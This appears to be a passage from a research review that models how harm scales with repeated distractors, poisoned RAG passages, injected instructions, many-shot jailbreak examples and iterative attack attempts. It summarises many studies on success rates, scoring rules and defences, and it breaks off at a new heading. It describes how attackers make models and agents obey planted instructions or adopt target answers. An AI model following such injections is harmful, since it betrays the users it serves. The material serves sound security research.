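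The results with random Wikipedia passages as filler are harder to explain. These passages probably compete more strongly than repeated sentences about grass and sky, which would narrow the gap and make the curve straighter. But for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the drop ratio was higher with random filler (0.83) than with easy filler (0.58). It was slightly lower on TriviaQA and about the same on PopQA. Results across models were also mixed. Llama-3.2-1B had a wider average gap (6.52) than the 8B model (5.83), and its drop ratio was higher on Natural Questions and TriviaQA but lower on PopQA and HotpotQA.

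### Experiments that changed the attention

If hard distractors do harm by taking attention from the correct passage, returning some of it should help. Gao and colleagues tried this by lowering the softmax temperature, a number τ that divides every score before the exponential. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) showed that softmax attention inevitably spreads out as the number of items grows, and that a lower temperature concentrates it again. Setting τ = 0.9 raises the hard margin from 2.5 to 2.8. At p = 10%, the corrected formula then gives the correct passage 13% of the attention, up from 10%.

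Accuracy fell instead, at every share of hard distractors that Gao and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B. They explain that the model was trained with τ = 1, so a different value disrupts its calculations even if the attention looks better. That is plausible, because attention has many functions besides finding the answer. It also means the experiment could not isolate the effect of returning attention to the correct passage, and the theory still lacks a successful test of this kind.

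A more selective experiment, on models that answer questions about images, gives partial support. *Back to the Question* (2026) reports that distracting images interfered even when the model had selected the right one. Blocking attention from the text to the distracting images in the model's middle layers reversed 47% of the failures that distraction had caused, while blocking attention between the images reversed only 10%. This is causal evidence that attention to distractors produces some errors, though the experiment tested images rather than long documents.

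In text models, the evidence is mostly correlational. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended far more to distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. But a model that has already settled on a distractor's answer would also attend to that distractor while writing the answer, so the error might have caused some of the extra attention.

Full attention to the right text also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) blocked all attention to irrelevant tokens, so the model could use only the evidence and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens between the two, a Llama 8B model's accuracy on school mathematics problems still fell by 20 points from 86%, and Mistral-7B's fell by 15 points from 65%. This is another reason not to treat attention as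 a direct measure of accuracy, although length cannot explain the curves Gao and colleagues measured, because they held it constant.

### A rule from animal learning

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their model of conditioning in 1972. It describes how an animal learns that a signal, such as a bell, predicts an outcome, such as food. Each time the two occur together, the strength of the association, V, changes by

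ΔV = αβ(λ − V_total).

Here α is how noticeable the signal is, β is a learning rate, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and V_total is the combined strength of all the signals present. The bracket measures surprise. The animal learns most from the first pairings because it does not yet expect the food. If the bell already predicts the food perfectly, the animal learns almost nothing about a light added to the bell. Psychologists call this blocking, and explaining it was one of the model's main successes. According to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, no theory of associative learning from animal research in the preceding 25 years had been more influential, though the review also covers the model's failures.

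Wang and colleagues apply the rule to a context that mixes several types of information. They let V_i be the probability that the model bases its output on type i, and write

ΔV_i = αβ(λ − V_i − γ × the sum of the other V's),

where γ sets how strongly the other types count. They then assume that all the probabilities add up to 1 and that λ = 1. The sum of the other V's is therefore 1 − V_i, and substitution gives

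ΔV_i = αβ(1 − γ)(1 − V_i).

The paper instead prints αβ/(1 − γ) as the factor in front, dividing by 1 − γ where it should multiply. The difference matters most at γ = 1, which Wang and colleagues give as the usual value. There, the printed version divides by zero, while the correct one gives no change. No change fits the original theory, in which learning stops once the total association reaches its maximum because nothing is surprising anymore.

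To get any change, γ has to be below 1. The constants then combine into a single number k, and the rule becomes ΔV = k(1 − V). Each new item closes a fraction k of the remaining distance to 1. Starting from V = 0, the remaining distance is 1 − k after one item, (1 − k)² after two and (1 − k)ⁿ after n, so

V = 1 − (1 − k)ⁿ.

This is the formula for the cumulative failure rate of independent exposures, with k in place of q, so it can describe either an animal that learns less each time or a series of unrelated chances. The simplified rule also loses much of what made the Rescorla–Wagner model distinctive. Like earlier theories, it makes learning depend on the current strength of the signal itself, whereas Rescorla and Wagner made learning depend on the total strength of all signals.

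### Does the rule explain the behaviour or fit it?

The rule mostly fits the curve rather than explaining it. Wang and colleagues sampled points from each model's measured curve, estimated the coefficients by regression and used the fitted rule to predict the rest. The misplaced factor makes no practical difference here, since the regression finds whatever value of k works best. But good predictions then show only that the curve is smooth and flattens at roughly the right rate, not that anything like conditioning takes place. Wang and colleagues describe the connection as approximate and note that animals learn over many experiences, whereas a model reads its context in a single pass.

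That difference creates a contradiction. Suppose a context has ten useful and ten bad segments, with k = 0.3. If the calculation starts with the useful segments and adds the bad ones, the bad type ends with 97% of the influence. If it starts with the bad segments and adds the useful ones, the useful type ends with 97%, even though the context is the same. An animal experiences events in a particular order, so a different order can have a different result. Wang and colleagues rotated the segments through every position, so their experiment had no such order.

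The fit is also uneven. Llama-3.2 lost 7 points of response quality at the first bad segment and only about one more over the next eighteen, which a k near 0.9 describes well. Qwen2 took 46% of its total loss at the first segment. If quality falls in proportion to V, the same k would lower the score to about 49 after five segments, but the measured score was 59. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept getting worse on the programming task, with no plateau. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the second faulty block did more harm than the first, which is impossible under a rule where each step must be smaller than the last.

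Psychologists have long warned against inferring a mechanism from an average curve. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recalls William Estes's argument that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same average. It gives the example of people who each discover a rule suddenly, but at different times, so that the group seems to learn gradually. *Slow or sudden* makes the same point about laboratory animals. Similarly, a language model's answer to each question might switch suddenly from right to wrong after a different number of misleading passages, and the average over hundreds of questions would still be smooth.

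### One wrong answer may be enough

The third explanation is redundancy: each question can fail only once. Suppose a question asks which year a bridge opened, and a distractor gives the opening year of a similar bridge. If the model answers with that year, the question counts as wrong, and a second passage about the similar bridge can't add to the harm. The harm therefore flattens even if every passage is equally persuasive.

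In the simplest version, a share s of the questions is vulnerable, and each misleading passage has the same independent chance q of changing the answer to a vulnerable one. After n passages, the share of all questions that have failed is

s × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ).

The curve flattens at s. If q is 0.9, the first passage does nine tenths of the damage, much as in Llama-3.2. If q is 0.01, a hundred passages together do about 63% of the damage, so redundancy does not guarantee that one passage does most of it. Under redundancy, accuracy can also stay well above zero however many misleading passages there are, because some questions have no wrong answer that the model is likely to adopt.

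Some evidence fits this explanation without testing it directly. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models mentioned the distractor much more often in wrong answers than in correct ones, and often carried it through their reasoning to the conclusion. This pattern is more likely if a particular distractor supplied the error than if the correct evidence merely became less prominent, because in the second case the model might give an unrelated guess or no answer.

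However, *Lost in the Noise* found that entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, kept rising as the number of hard distractors grew. Extra passages can therefore make a model less certain even after the first has changed its answer. They might also change its answers to other questions, where one distractor wasn't enough.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations differ in what they predict when an experimenter changes something other than the number of misleading passages.

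| Experiment | Attention | Adapted Rescorla–Wagner rule | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one misleading passage, compared with ten different ones that match the question equally well | Similar harm | Similar harm, if all are of the same type | Much less harm from the copies |
| Ordinary passages instead of bland filler | A straighter curve | The same shape | The same shape |
| One useful segment among nineteen bad ones | The useful segment has little influence unless it matches much better | The useful segment has a large influence because it is rare | The wrong answer usually remains |

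The first comparison would be the most informative. Ten copies of a passage take as much attention as ten different passages with the same scores, so the attention theory predicts that the correct passage loses the same amount of attention in both cases. Under redundancy, a copy repeats a wrong answer that has already misled the model or failed to, whereas a different passage offers another chance to mislead it. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran this comparison. The random-filler results partly address the second comparison, and they do not show the straighter curve that the attention theory predicts.

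The third follows from Wang and colleagues' claim that models favour whatever is less common in the context. If so, removing the last useful segment should cause a second steep fall. Their curves end with one useful segment left, so they do not show whether this happens.

The attention and redundancy explanations could both be right. Attention might determine whether a misleading passage affects the output, while redundancy limits how much more harm the next one can do. If questions also need different amounts of attention on the correct passage, accuracy would fall more gradually than attention, as it did in Llama-3.1-8B. Tracking individual questions as more misleading passages are added would test this. If one passage is enough to change an answer, a model that gets a question wrong with ten misleading passages should usually still get it wrong with a hundred, often giving the same wrong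 answer.

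## Is one planted passage or injected instruction enough?

One planted passage is often enough to change what a RAG system answers. The success rate depends on how researchers score the answer, what other evidence the model sees and how much work the attacker put into the passage. One injected instruction can also be enough, but hardly anyone has measured how much a second or a fifth would add.

Most of the misleading passages in the long-context experiments were ordinary text. An attacker instead writes a passage to produce a particular wrong answer, called the target. The attacker may plant only one or a few passages per question, so researchers can count the dose in individual passages.

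### One passage compared with five

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, took 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and planted either one or five passages per question in the collection that the system searched. The system gave the five best-matching passages to Llama-3-8B. Dahal and Xiong used string matching to check whether each answer contained the target. On HotpotQA, 17 of the 100 answers contained the target with no planted passages, 60 with one and 96 with five. On Natural Questions, the counts were 2, 64 and 92.

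To find out whether the passages worked only in combination, they reran the target-positive questions with one planted passage at a time. On Natural Questions with five planted passages, at least one passage was sufficient alone in 91 of 92 cases. On HotpotQA, this was true in all 96 cases.

The test covered only questions on which the attack had already succeeded, and a question passed if any one of its planted passages worked, so the 99% figure is not the success rate of a single planted passage. On HotpotQA, planted passages had also filled all five places in the context, so when only one was kept, the model had nothing else to read. When a single planted passage appeared alongside ordinary ones, it produced the target in 60 cases out of 100.

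With one passage planted, the target appeared much more often when the HotpotQA context held none of the passages needed for the correct answer. It appeared in 19 of those 22 answers (86%), compared with 31 of 57 (54%) when some of the needed passages remained and 10 of 21 (48%) when all of them did.

If each planted passage had an independent 60% chance of producing the target, five would succeed 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, of the time. The observed 96% is close, but it includes answers that contained the target without any attack. Excluding those leaves 83 HotpotQA questions, where one passage changed 46 answers and five changed 79, compared with the 82 the formula predicts. On Natural Questions, one passage changed 62 of 98 answers and five changed 90, compared with a predicted 97. Five passages therefore changed slightly fewer answers than five independent chances would, and the curve flattened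 mainly because few answers were left to change.

Five planted passages, however, also had the advantage of pushing the correct evidence out of the context. Dahal and Xiong therefore also ran HotpotQA with ten retrieved passages, which normally leaves room for ordinary ones. The target appeared in 59 answers with one planted passage and 78 with five. Of the 85 answers that did not contain the target beforehand, one passage changed 45 and five changed 64. If the passages had acted independently, five would have changed 83. One passage therefore did 70% as much harm as five. This fits the redundancy explanation, in which some questions are vulnerable to the first misleading passage and others resist several.

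Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, was about as vulnerable. With five retrieved passages, it gave 8 target-positive answers on HotpotQA at a dose of zero, 57 at a dose of one and 95 at a dose of five.

### Mentioning the target or endorsing it

String matching also counts answers that mention the target only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read 20 answers in which the target appeared only after they switched on a defence. Six endorsed the target, and the other 14 questioned or rejected the planted evidence. They therefore had gpt-4o-mini judge whether each answer in the main experiment endorsed the target. The table gives the number of endorsing answers out of 100, and the number the independence formula predicts for five passages based on the result for one.

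| Questions and scoring rule | One planted passage | Five planted passages | Predicted for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, string matching | 60 | 96 | 99 |
| HotpotQA, judged endorsement | 35 | 77 | 88 |
| Natural Questions, string matching | 64 | 92 | 99 |
| Natural Questions, judged endorsement | 42 | 59 | 93 |

One planted passage usually succeeds when measured by string matching but usually fails when measured by judged endorsement. On the endorsement measure, one passage does less than half as much harm as five on HotpotQA and 71% as much on Natural Questions. However, the judge was uncertain about 25 of the five-passage answers on Natural Questions, and the table does not count those as endorsements. When the judge gave a definite verdict, it agreed with human readers in 64 of 69 cases.

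The scoring rule matters just as much for injected instructions. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested models that assess safety notices for pilots. Injection raised the rate of compromised answers by 26 percentage points under the strictest of three scoring rules and by 72 under the broadest. Two studies may therefore report different success rates for the same injection only because they define success differently.

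### Rising success after retrieval is saturated

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) also measured an intermediate dose, with one, three or five passages planted per question. The system, LightRAG, answered questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and cited its references. He divided 150 questions into two groups of 75 and asked each question three times.

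An attack counted as a strict success only if the answer gave the attacker's value, left out the correct one and was not a refusal. He also recorded how often answers left out the correct value, whatever they said instead.

| Planted passages | Strict success, group 1 | Strict success, group 2 | Correct value missing, group 1 | Correct value missing, group 2 | Planted share of cited references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
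| 1 | 16.0% | 10.7% | 40.4% | 33.8% | about 22% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.1% | 49.3% | 46.2% | about 32% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 26.7% | 60.0% | 62.2% | about 42% |

With one planted passage, every answer already cited it, so adding more could not improve retrieval. Success still rose because the extra passages changed the mix of evidence. The number of references per answer grew from about 4.5 to 12. Ordinary references grew from about 3.5 to 7, so the planted passages did not push out correct material, but planted references grew faster. The strict success rate stayed at roughly 50% to 60% of the planted share of references at all three doses. We would expect this if passages compete for influence, as in the attention explanation, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the planted share from that of the number of planted passages.

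Averaged over the two groups, the first passage produced a strict success rate of 13%, the next two together added 3 points and the last two added 8. The first passage therefore did just over half the harm that five did, but the curve did not flatten afterwards. The faster rise at the end may be chance, because each group had only 75 questions. He reshuffled the results 50,000 times and never got an overall upward trend as strong, so that trend is not chance. Five independent chances of 13% would have given a rate of 51%, about twice what He observed, so the later passages added to the harm, but each added much less on average than the first.

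The strict rule He used can also miss harm. In three further cases, He planted a single document of a different kind and collected 18 answers. All 18 presented the false value as current, so a reader who followed them would have used the wrong number. None counted as a strict success, because they also gave the correct value and described it as out of date.

### When the smallest dose nearly reaches the ceiling

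Some attacks succeed so often at the smallest dose that larger doses can add little. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report success rates above 91% on Natural Questions and above 92% on HotpotQA at the smallest dose they tested, and the rates approached 100% as they planted more. On MS-MARCO, a set of real web searches, success rose from 84% to 97% as they increased the number of one type of document from one to five.

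Those rates reflect the attacker's effort as well as the dose. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues could try up to 25 versions of the attack on each question, and Gemini-2.0-Flash gave the target answer on 88% of Natural Questions and 83% of MS-MARCO questions. With one fixed version, the rates were 50% and 22%. The number of planted documents was the same in both cases, so a curve drawn against that number alone would hide most of the difference.

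The smallest dose in *InceptionRAG* is also a pair of documents that support the target only together. The curve has a threshold if we count documents, with little or no effect expected at one and a steep rise at two, but it saturates almost immediately if we count pairs.

Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, spread a false claim over five documents that each gave it weak support. They tested 108 configurations and attribute the effect to the documents' accumulated support rather than to one dominant document. The attack became more effective when the system retrieved more documents at once, because more of the weakly supporting documents then appeared together. Retrieving only a few passages can therefore protect a system against such attacks.

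However, attacks designed to need a combination of passages sometimes work without it. Dahal and Xiong tried 311 attacks that were supposed to work only when the model combined a planted passage with a genuine one. The target appeared in 27 answers, but in 17 of those the planted passage was enough without the genuine one. Only 7 met the strict test that both passages were necessary, and none did with Llama-3.1-70B.

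Adding planted passages can lower an attacker's success rate if the passages promote different answers. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had up to four attackers target the same question. One method succeeded 84% of the time alone but only about 20% of the time against three rivals. Most of the other methods fell below 20%, and only one stayed above 80%. Each attacker's success rate can fall without the system becoming safer, because another attacker may succeed instead.

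### Biased memories in agents

Contaminated memories can affect an agent that stores its past work and consults it later. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) put answers chosen by a biased evaluator into an agent's memory and varied the share of biased memories from 20% to 100%. The study measured the response as the distance between the scores of agents that used biased memories and agents that used clean ones, where zero means no effect.

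| Bias of the evaluator | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers answers that cite authorities | 2.1 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 23.0 | 16.8 |
| Prefers longer answers | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

In a single run, the curve for the preference for authorities appeared to rise to a peak at 80% and then fall. Liu suggests that the model may correct itself when all its memories share the same bias, but this bias had no effect in 15 later runs, so the fall may not be real.

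With the preference for length, harm rose nearly linearly with contamination, and the first 20% of contamination did 12% of the total harm. This is one of the few results in which early exposures clearly do not cause a disproportionate share of the harm, but it holds only for an older DeepSeek model. A newer DeepSeek model showed no effect, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single exploratory run.

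### Many-shot prompting

In many-shot prompting, an attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving, and the model continues the pattern. The dose is the number of examples. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested up to 48 examples on Llama-3.1-8B and reproduced a power law that Anil and colleagues had found across various models.

The power law does not describe the success rate directly. It describes the negative log-likelihood, L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a particular unwanted reply. (Ackerman and Panickssery average L over the tokens of the reply, which does not change the exponent.) A lower L means a more likely reply, and with n examples

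L(n) = c·n⁻ᵃ,

where c is the value after one example and a sets how quickly it falls.

To see what this does to p, suppose that c is 10 and a is one half. L then halves each time the number of examples quadruples:

| Examples | L | Probability of the unwanted reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.63 | 54% |

The first few examples lower L the most, but p rises little until there are more than four. Between 4 and 16 examples, each one adds about 0.6 percentage points to p, three times as much as between 1 and 4. Beyond 16, each adds less. A power law in L can therefore produce an S-shaped curve in p, with an apparent threshold.

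The measured attacks fit this pattern. Four examples were generally ineffective against the original model, while the longest prompts, with 48 examples for most of the datasets, were highly effective. A test with only a few examples would have made the model look safe. Earlier work had suggested that further training changes only c, which postpones the attack's success without preventing it. Ackerman and Panickssery found that further training on such attacks also reduced a, in some cases to about zero, so adding examples no longer helped the attacker.

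### Repeated instructions

The results for planted passages can't be applied to prompt injection, because an injected instruction works only if the model obeys it, not if the model merely treats it as evidence. In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 injected instructions reached the top five search results. Two small models read those results and answered under two different prompts each, giving 416 attacked answers. None of the answers was confirmed to follow the injected instruction, although 16 remained unresolved.

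With a stronger attack or a weaker model, one instruction can be enough. In tests on twelve models, *ObliInjection* (2025) reports close to 100% success in most scenarios when an optimised injection occupied one segment out of 6 to 100. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) used one unoptimised injection per run. Every model read the injection, but overall success rates were 53% for GPT-4o-mini, 25% for DeepSeek Chat, 3% for GPT-5-mini and 0% for two Claude models.

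The averages come from almost all-or-nothing results. DeepSeek Chat followed the injection in all 8 runs where it arrived in a tool's output and in none of the 24 where it was already in the agent's memory. GPT-4o-mini followed it in every run of three scenarios and in none of the fourth. If the route decides the outcome, five copies sent to DeepSeek by the same route would succeed in about 25% of cases overall, the same as one copy, whereas the independence formula predicts 76%. We therefore can't infer much about the effect of several injections from the average success rate of one.

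To measure that effect, researchers have to vary the number of instructions and hold everything else fixed, which very few have done. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) first hid a single instruction in each of a set of scientific papers and asked twelve models to review them. This raised many low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings, though the effect varied sharply between model families. They then ran a controlled study on Gemini-3-Flash in which they included the same instruction one, three, five, seven or nine times. This design can test whether copies act as independent chances or the route decides the outcome. Each extra copy should help in the first case and add little in the second. But a study of one model can't establish the shape of the curve for others.

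Experiments that add copies of an injection are harder to interpret because each copy's position can also affect the result. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that injections at the end of a document or message were consistently more effective than those placed earlier. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) varies which tool call in an agent's sequence carries a single injection, so it measures the effect of position rather than number. If success rises after a second copy is added at the end, the better position may explain the entire increase. A fair test would compare two copies with a single copy tested separately in each of the same two positions. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) does vary the number of instructions, but it measures how well a detector finds them, not how often a model follows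 them.

Tools can also return false data that contains no injected instruction. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave agents 118 data-analysis tasks and altered one tool output per task, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points from a baseline of 92% to 99%, depending on the software that ran the agent. The true loss per false output was larger, because 14% to 26% of runs never received one.

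Repetition can do harm differently here, by removing an agent's chance to recover after the first false output has misled it. After one false output, an agent that tried again could get the correct figure because the underlying data was intact, and second attempts did improve the results. Tao and Yin then corrupted each later output as well, with a probability between 25% and 100%. The agents still checked their work, but a check could now return false data too, and they sometimes adopted the wrong answer after checking it.

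## Does an attacker's success level off over repeated attempts?

An attacker's success rate usually rises more slowly after the first several attempts, but few experiments have found a level at which it stops rising. In one recent test, fewer than 1% of first attempts against an agent succeeded, but attackers succeeded on 95% of tasks within 64 attempts.

Here the dose is the number of attempts on the same case. An attacker can resend the same text and hope that the model's random sampling produces a different answer, try random variants without looking at how earlier ones did, or revise the text after seeing why the last attempt failed. On a given case, the chance of success stays roughly the same with each resend or random variant, but revising can raise it.

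Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested how independent repeated attempts are of each other. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, a summarisation task with an injected instruction and sampled its answer to each prompt twice. Successes clustered only slightly by prompt, with a dispersion ratio of 1.24, where 1 would mean full independence. The most effective type of injection worked about half the time. From this, they calculated that an attacker using that type would have a 99.6% chance of at least one success with ten different prompts, and a 93.6% chance with one prompt repeated ten times. They did not run the ten attempts, and two samples per prompt are weak evidence about long runs.

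Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, compared resending the same prompt with drawing a new variant over much longer runs. The prompts were jailbreak attempts, which try to get a model to answer a harmful request that it was trained to refuse. Biroli made 100 random variants of each request and sampled up to 300 answers to each variant. In the fitted model, another sample from the same variant at first helps the attacker about as much as a new variant, but it starts to help less after about two samples for Llama-3.1-8B and about fifteen for Gemma-2-9B. Some variants are much more effective than others, so an attacker who keeps resending a poor one wastes most of the tries.

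### How unequal cases make a curve stall

Suppose half of all cases fail 50% of the time, the other half fail 1% of the time, and every try is independent.

| Attempts | Easy half broken | Hard half broken | All cases broken | Per-exposure failure rate at this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 75% | 2% | 38% | 17% |
| 5 | 97% | 5% | 51% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 55% | 1.1% |
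| 100 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 1.0% |

If an experimenter stopped after ten attempts, the curve would appear to have levelled off near one half. But the hard cases keep failing at the same rate, and after a hundred attempts most of them have failed too. The per-exposure failure rate falls from 26% to 1% because the easy cases have dropped out, even though no case has become harder to break.

When an attacker only repeats or redraws, compounding the average first-attempt rate overstates the later risk because some cases fail more easily than others. If every case had a 26% chance of failing on each attempt, about 95% would have failed after ten attempts, not 55%.

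### From a spread of rates to a power law

Real cases have many different failure rates rather than two. Let q be the rate for one case and S(n) the share of cases that have survived n attempts. Then S(n) is the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over all the cases. A case with rate q typically lasts about 1/q attempts, so the survivors after n attempts are mostly cases with q below about 1/n. If the share of cases with a rate below x is proportional to xᵇ when x is small, then for large n

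S(n) ≈ C·n⁻ᵇ,

where C is a constant. This is a power law in the share of survivors. For example, if the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, S(n) is exactly 1/(n + 1), which leaves 50% of cases after one attempt, 9% after ten and 1% after a hundred. No individual case follows a power law here. It comes entirely from averaging over cases, and from the most resistant ones in particular.

### The dispute over the curve's tail

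In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether jailbreaking curves have this form. Biroli reports that Feng and colleagues assumed the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. That assumption leads to a power law with a fixed exponent. They used it to predict success after a thousand attempts from the results of about a hundred.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argued that a strong enough attack changes the law. Their formula for the share of survivors after k attempts is

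C·k⁻ᵛ·e⁻ᵘᵏ,

where v plays the part of b above and u depends on the safest cases. If some cases are almost perfectly safe, u is zero and the power law continues forever. If even the safest case has some minimum chance of failing, u is above zero and the exponential factor eventually takes over. With a minimum chance of 1%, that factor removes only about 10% of the survivors by the tenth attempt, but nearly all of them by the thousandth. Halder and colleagues found roughly a power law when they sent harmful requests without an adversarial addition. With one, the survivors of Llama-3.2-3B fell away much faster. GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, stayed close to a power law even under attack.

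Biroli rejects both descriptions. In tests with up to 10,000 random variants of each of 400 requests, the exponent kept rising, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, so survivors disappeared faster than any fixed power law predicts. Biroli explains this with a log-normal spread of rates, which has fewer extremely resistant cases than a beta distribution. After fitting each formula to the first 100 attempts, Biroli predicted the share of survivors at up to 10,000 attempts. The log-normal predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 or less, while the beta predictions were off by up to about 2 and those from a simple power law by up to 20.

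On this account, the curve has an exponential part because only a limited number of requests were tested. Once an attacker has broken all but the hardest request in a set, the rest of the curve depends only on that request, and a single request with a constant success rate always gives an exponential. Biroli drew random subsets of the requests and found that the exponential part began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. The explanation could also account for what Halder and colleagues saw, since a stronger attack raises the success rate for the hardest request and brings the exponential part within the tested range.

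I̶n̶ practice the choice of judge matters as much as the choice of formula.

Biroli's main judge, an automatic classifier, flagged 4.4% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B, but a human reader agreed with only 14% of its flags. False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts just as real failures do, so a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will count 63% of safe cases as broken after a hundred attempts. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, and the exponent still rose. The human reader agreed with 79% of that judge's flags.

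Biroli has the better evidence on the models tested, but those were open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has run the same comparison on a leading model. The three formulas can look alike over the first hundred attempts and differ greatly over ten thousand, because they rest on different assumptions about a few very resistant cases. All three also assume that attempts do not improve, and Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that revise each text in response to the last result.

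### Attackers who learn from failure

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from real websites and tested them on seven web-browsing agents. For each of 1,024 tasks, the first attempt used the original injection. After each failure, a language model used the agent's response to rewrite the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The last column of the table shows how often at least one of 64 independent attempts would succeed if every task had the average first-attempt success rate.

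| Agent's model | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | 64 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |

Ranking the agents by first-attempt success rate does not give the same order as ranking them by final rate. GPT-5.5 had the lowest first-attempt rate, but its final rate was more than twice that of Sonnet 5. Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 had equal first-attempt rates, but their final rates were almost 17 points apart. Part of the reason is that the lowest first-attempt rates are based on only five or six successes. Revising the attack also does not always raise the final rate above what the independence formula gives.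 Sonnet 5's final rate was less than half of the formula's figure, probably because a few tasks were easy to attack and most were very hard.

For Flash-Lite, the formula predicts the final figure almost exactly, but only by coincidence. After eight attempts, it predicts 28%, while the measured rate was 79%. The per-exposure failure rate was 4% at the first attempt, averaged about 19% over the next seven and then fell to about 2% over the remaining 56. The curve is therefore S-shaped, with revision making each attempt more effective at first. The rate may have fallen later because only hard tasks remained, because the attacker had run out of good ideas, or both.

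Chen and colleagues repeated the Flash-Lite test with a detector that screened each page before the agent read it. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, and the attacker's first-attempt success rate fell to 1.4%. Success still reached 60% after eight attempts, 70% after sixteen and 84% after 64. Between the sixteenth attempt and the last, each attempt succeeded on about 1.3% of the tasks that had survived so far, so the success rate was still rising slowly and had not leveled off.

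Success also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, 41% of attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer succeeded within 64 attempts, compared with 8% of those that had to change something in its workspace, such as a file or a message.

### How long the first success takes

Researchers can record how many attempts each success needed, rather than count successes at a fixed number of attempts. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) did this in a public competition in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Participants knew which defence they faced and received feedback on every submission. In the first phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions succeeded.

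Teams that eventually beat a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. The average was 159 against a detector that monitors the model's internal activations, and 506 against a language model that acted as a judge. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed, especially against the stronger defences. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini and the attacker also had to extract a sensitive figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the classifier, but only 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences together.

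For the classifier, the number of attempts that successful teams needed had a standard deviation of 426, almost five times the mean of 89. The two would be about equal if every submission had the same chance of success. Most successful teams must have needed far fewer than 89 submissions, while a few needed thousands. Differences in skill would produce this pattern, and so would teams reusing a successful attack from another part of the competition, which Abdelnabi and colleagues say happened often. A defender who treats the average of 89 attempts as a safety margin would badly underestimate the best attackers.

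In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attack that revises its text after each failure, and recorded the step at which it first succeeded. They used 248 cases from InjectAgent, a set of tests for agents that use tools, and counted the starting text as step 1.

| Model | Average step of first success | Overall attack success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.62 | 90% |
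| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.96 | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.07 | 45% |
| GLM-5.1 | 6.21 | 33% |

On average, attacks took more steps to succeed against the models where they succeeded less often. But these averages, like those from the email competition, include only successful attacks, and a single average can combine two different curves. For GLM-5.1, the overall average was 6.21 steps, but it was 1.55 when the attacker wanted to steal data and 8.96 when the attacker wanted a directly harmful action.

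The same researchers examined the internals of Qwen3.5-27B to find out why revision works. As the attack revised its text, the model paid more attention to the injected part in its middle-to-late layers. Blocking that attention reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 when they blocked it in earlier layers. They propose that an injection succeeds once the attention it receives passes a threshold. If so, failed revisions may each bring the attack closer to succeeding, and an attacker's early failures are not evidence that the case is safe. But the sample is small, and most of the attacks still succeeded despite the blocking.

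### Swarms of attacking agents

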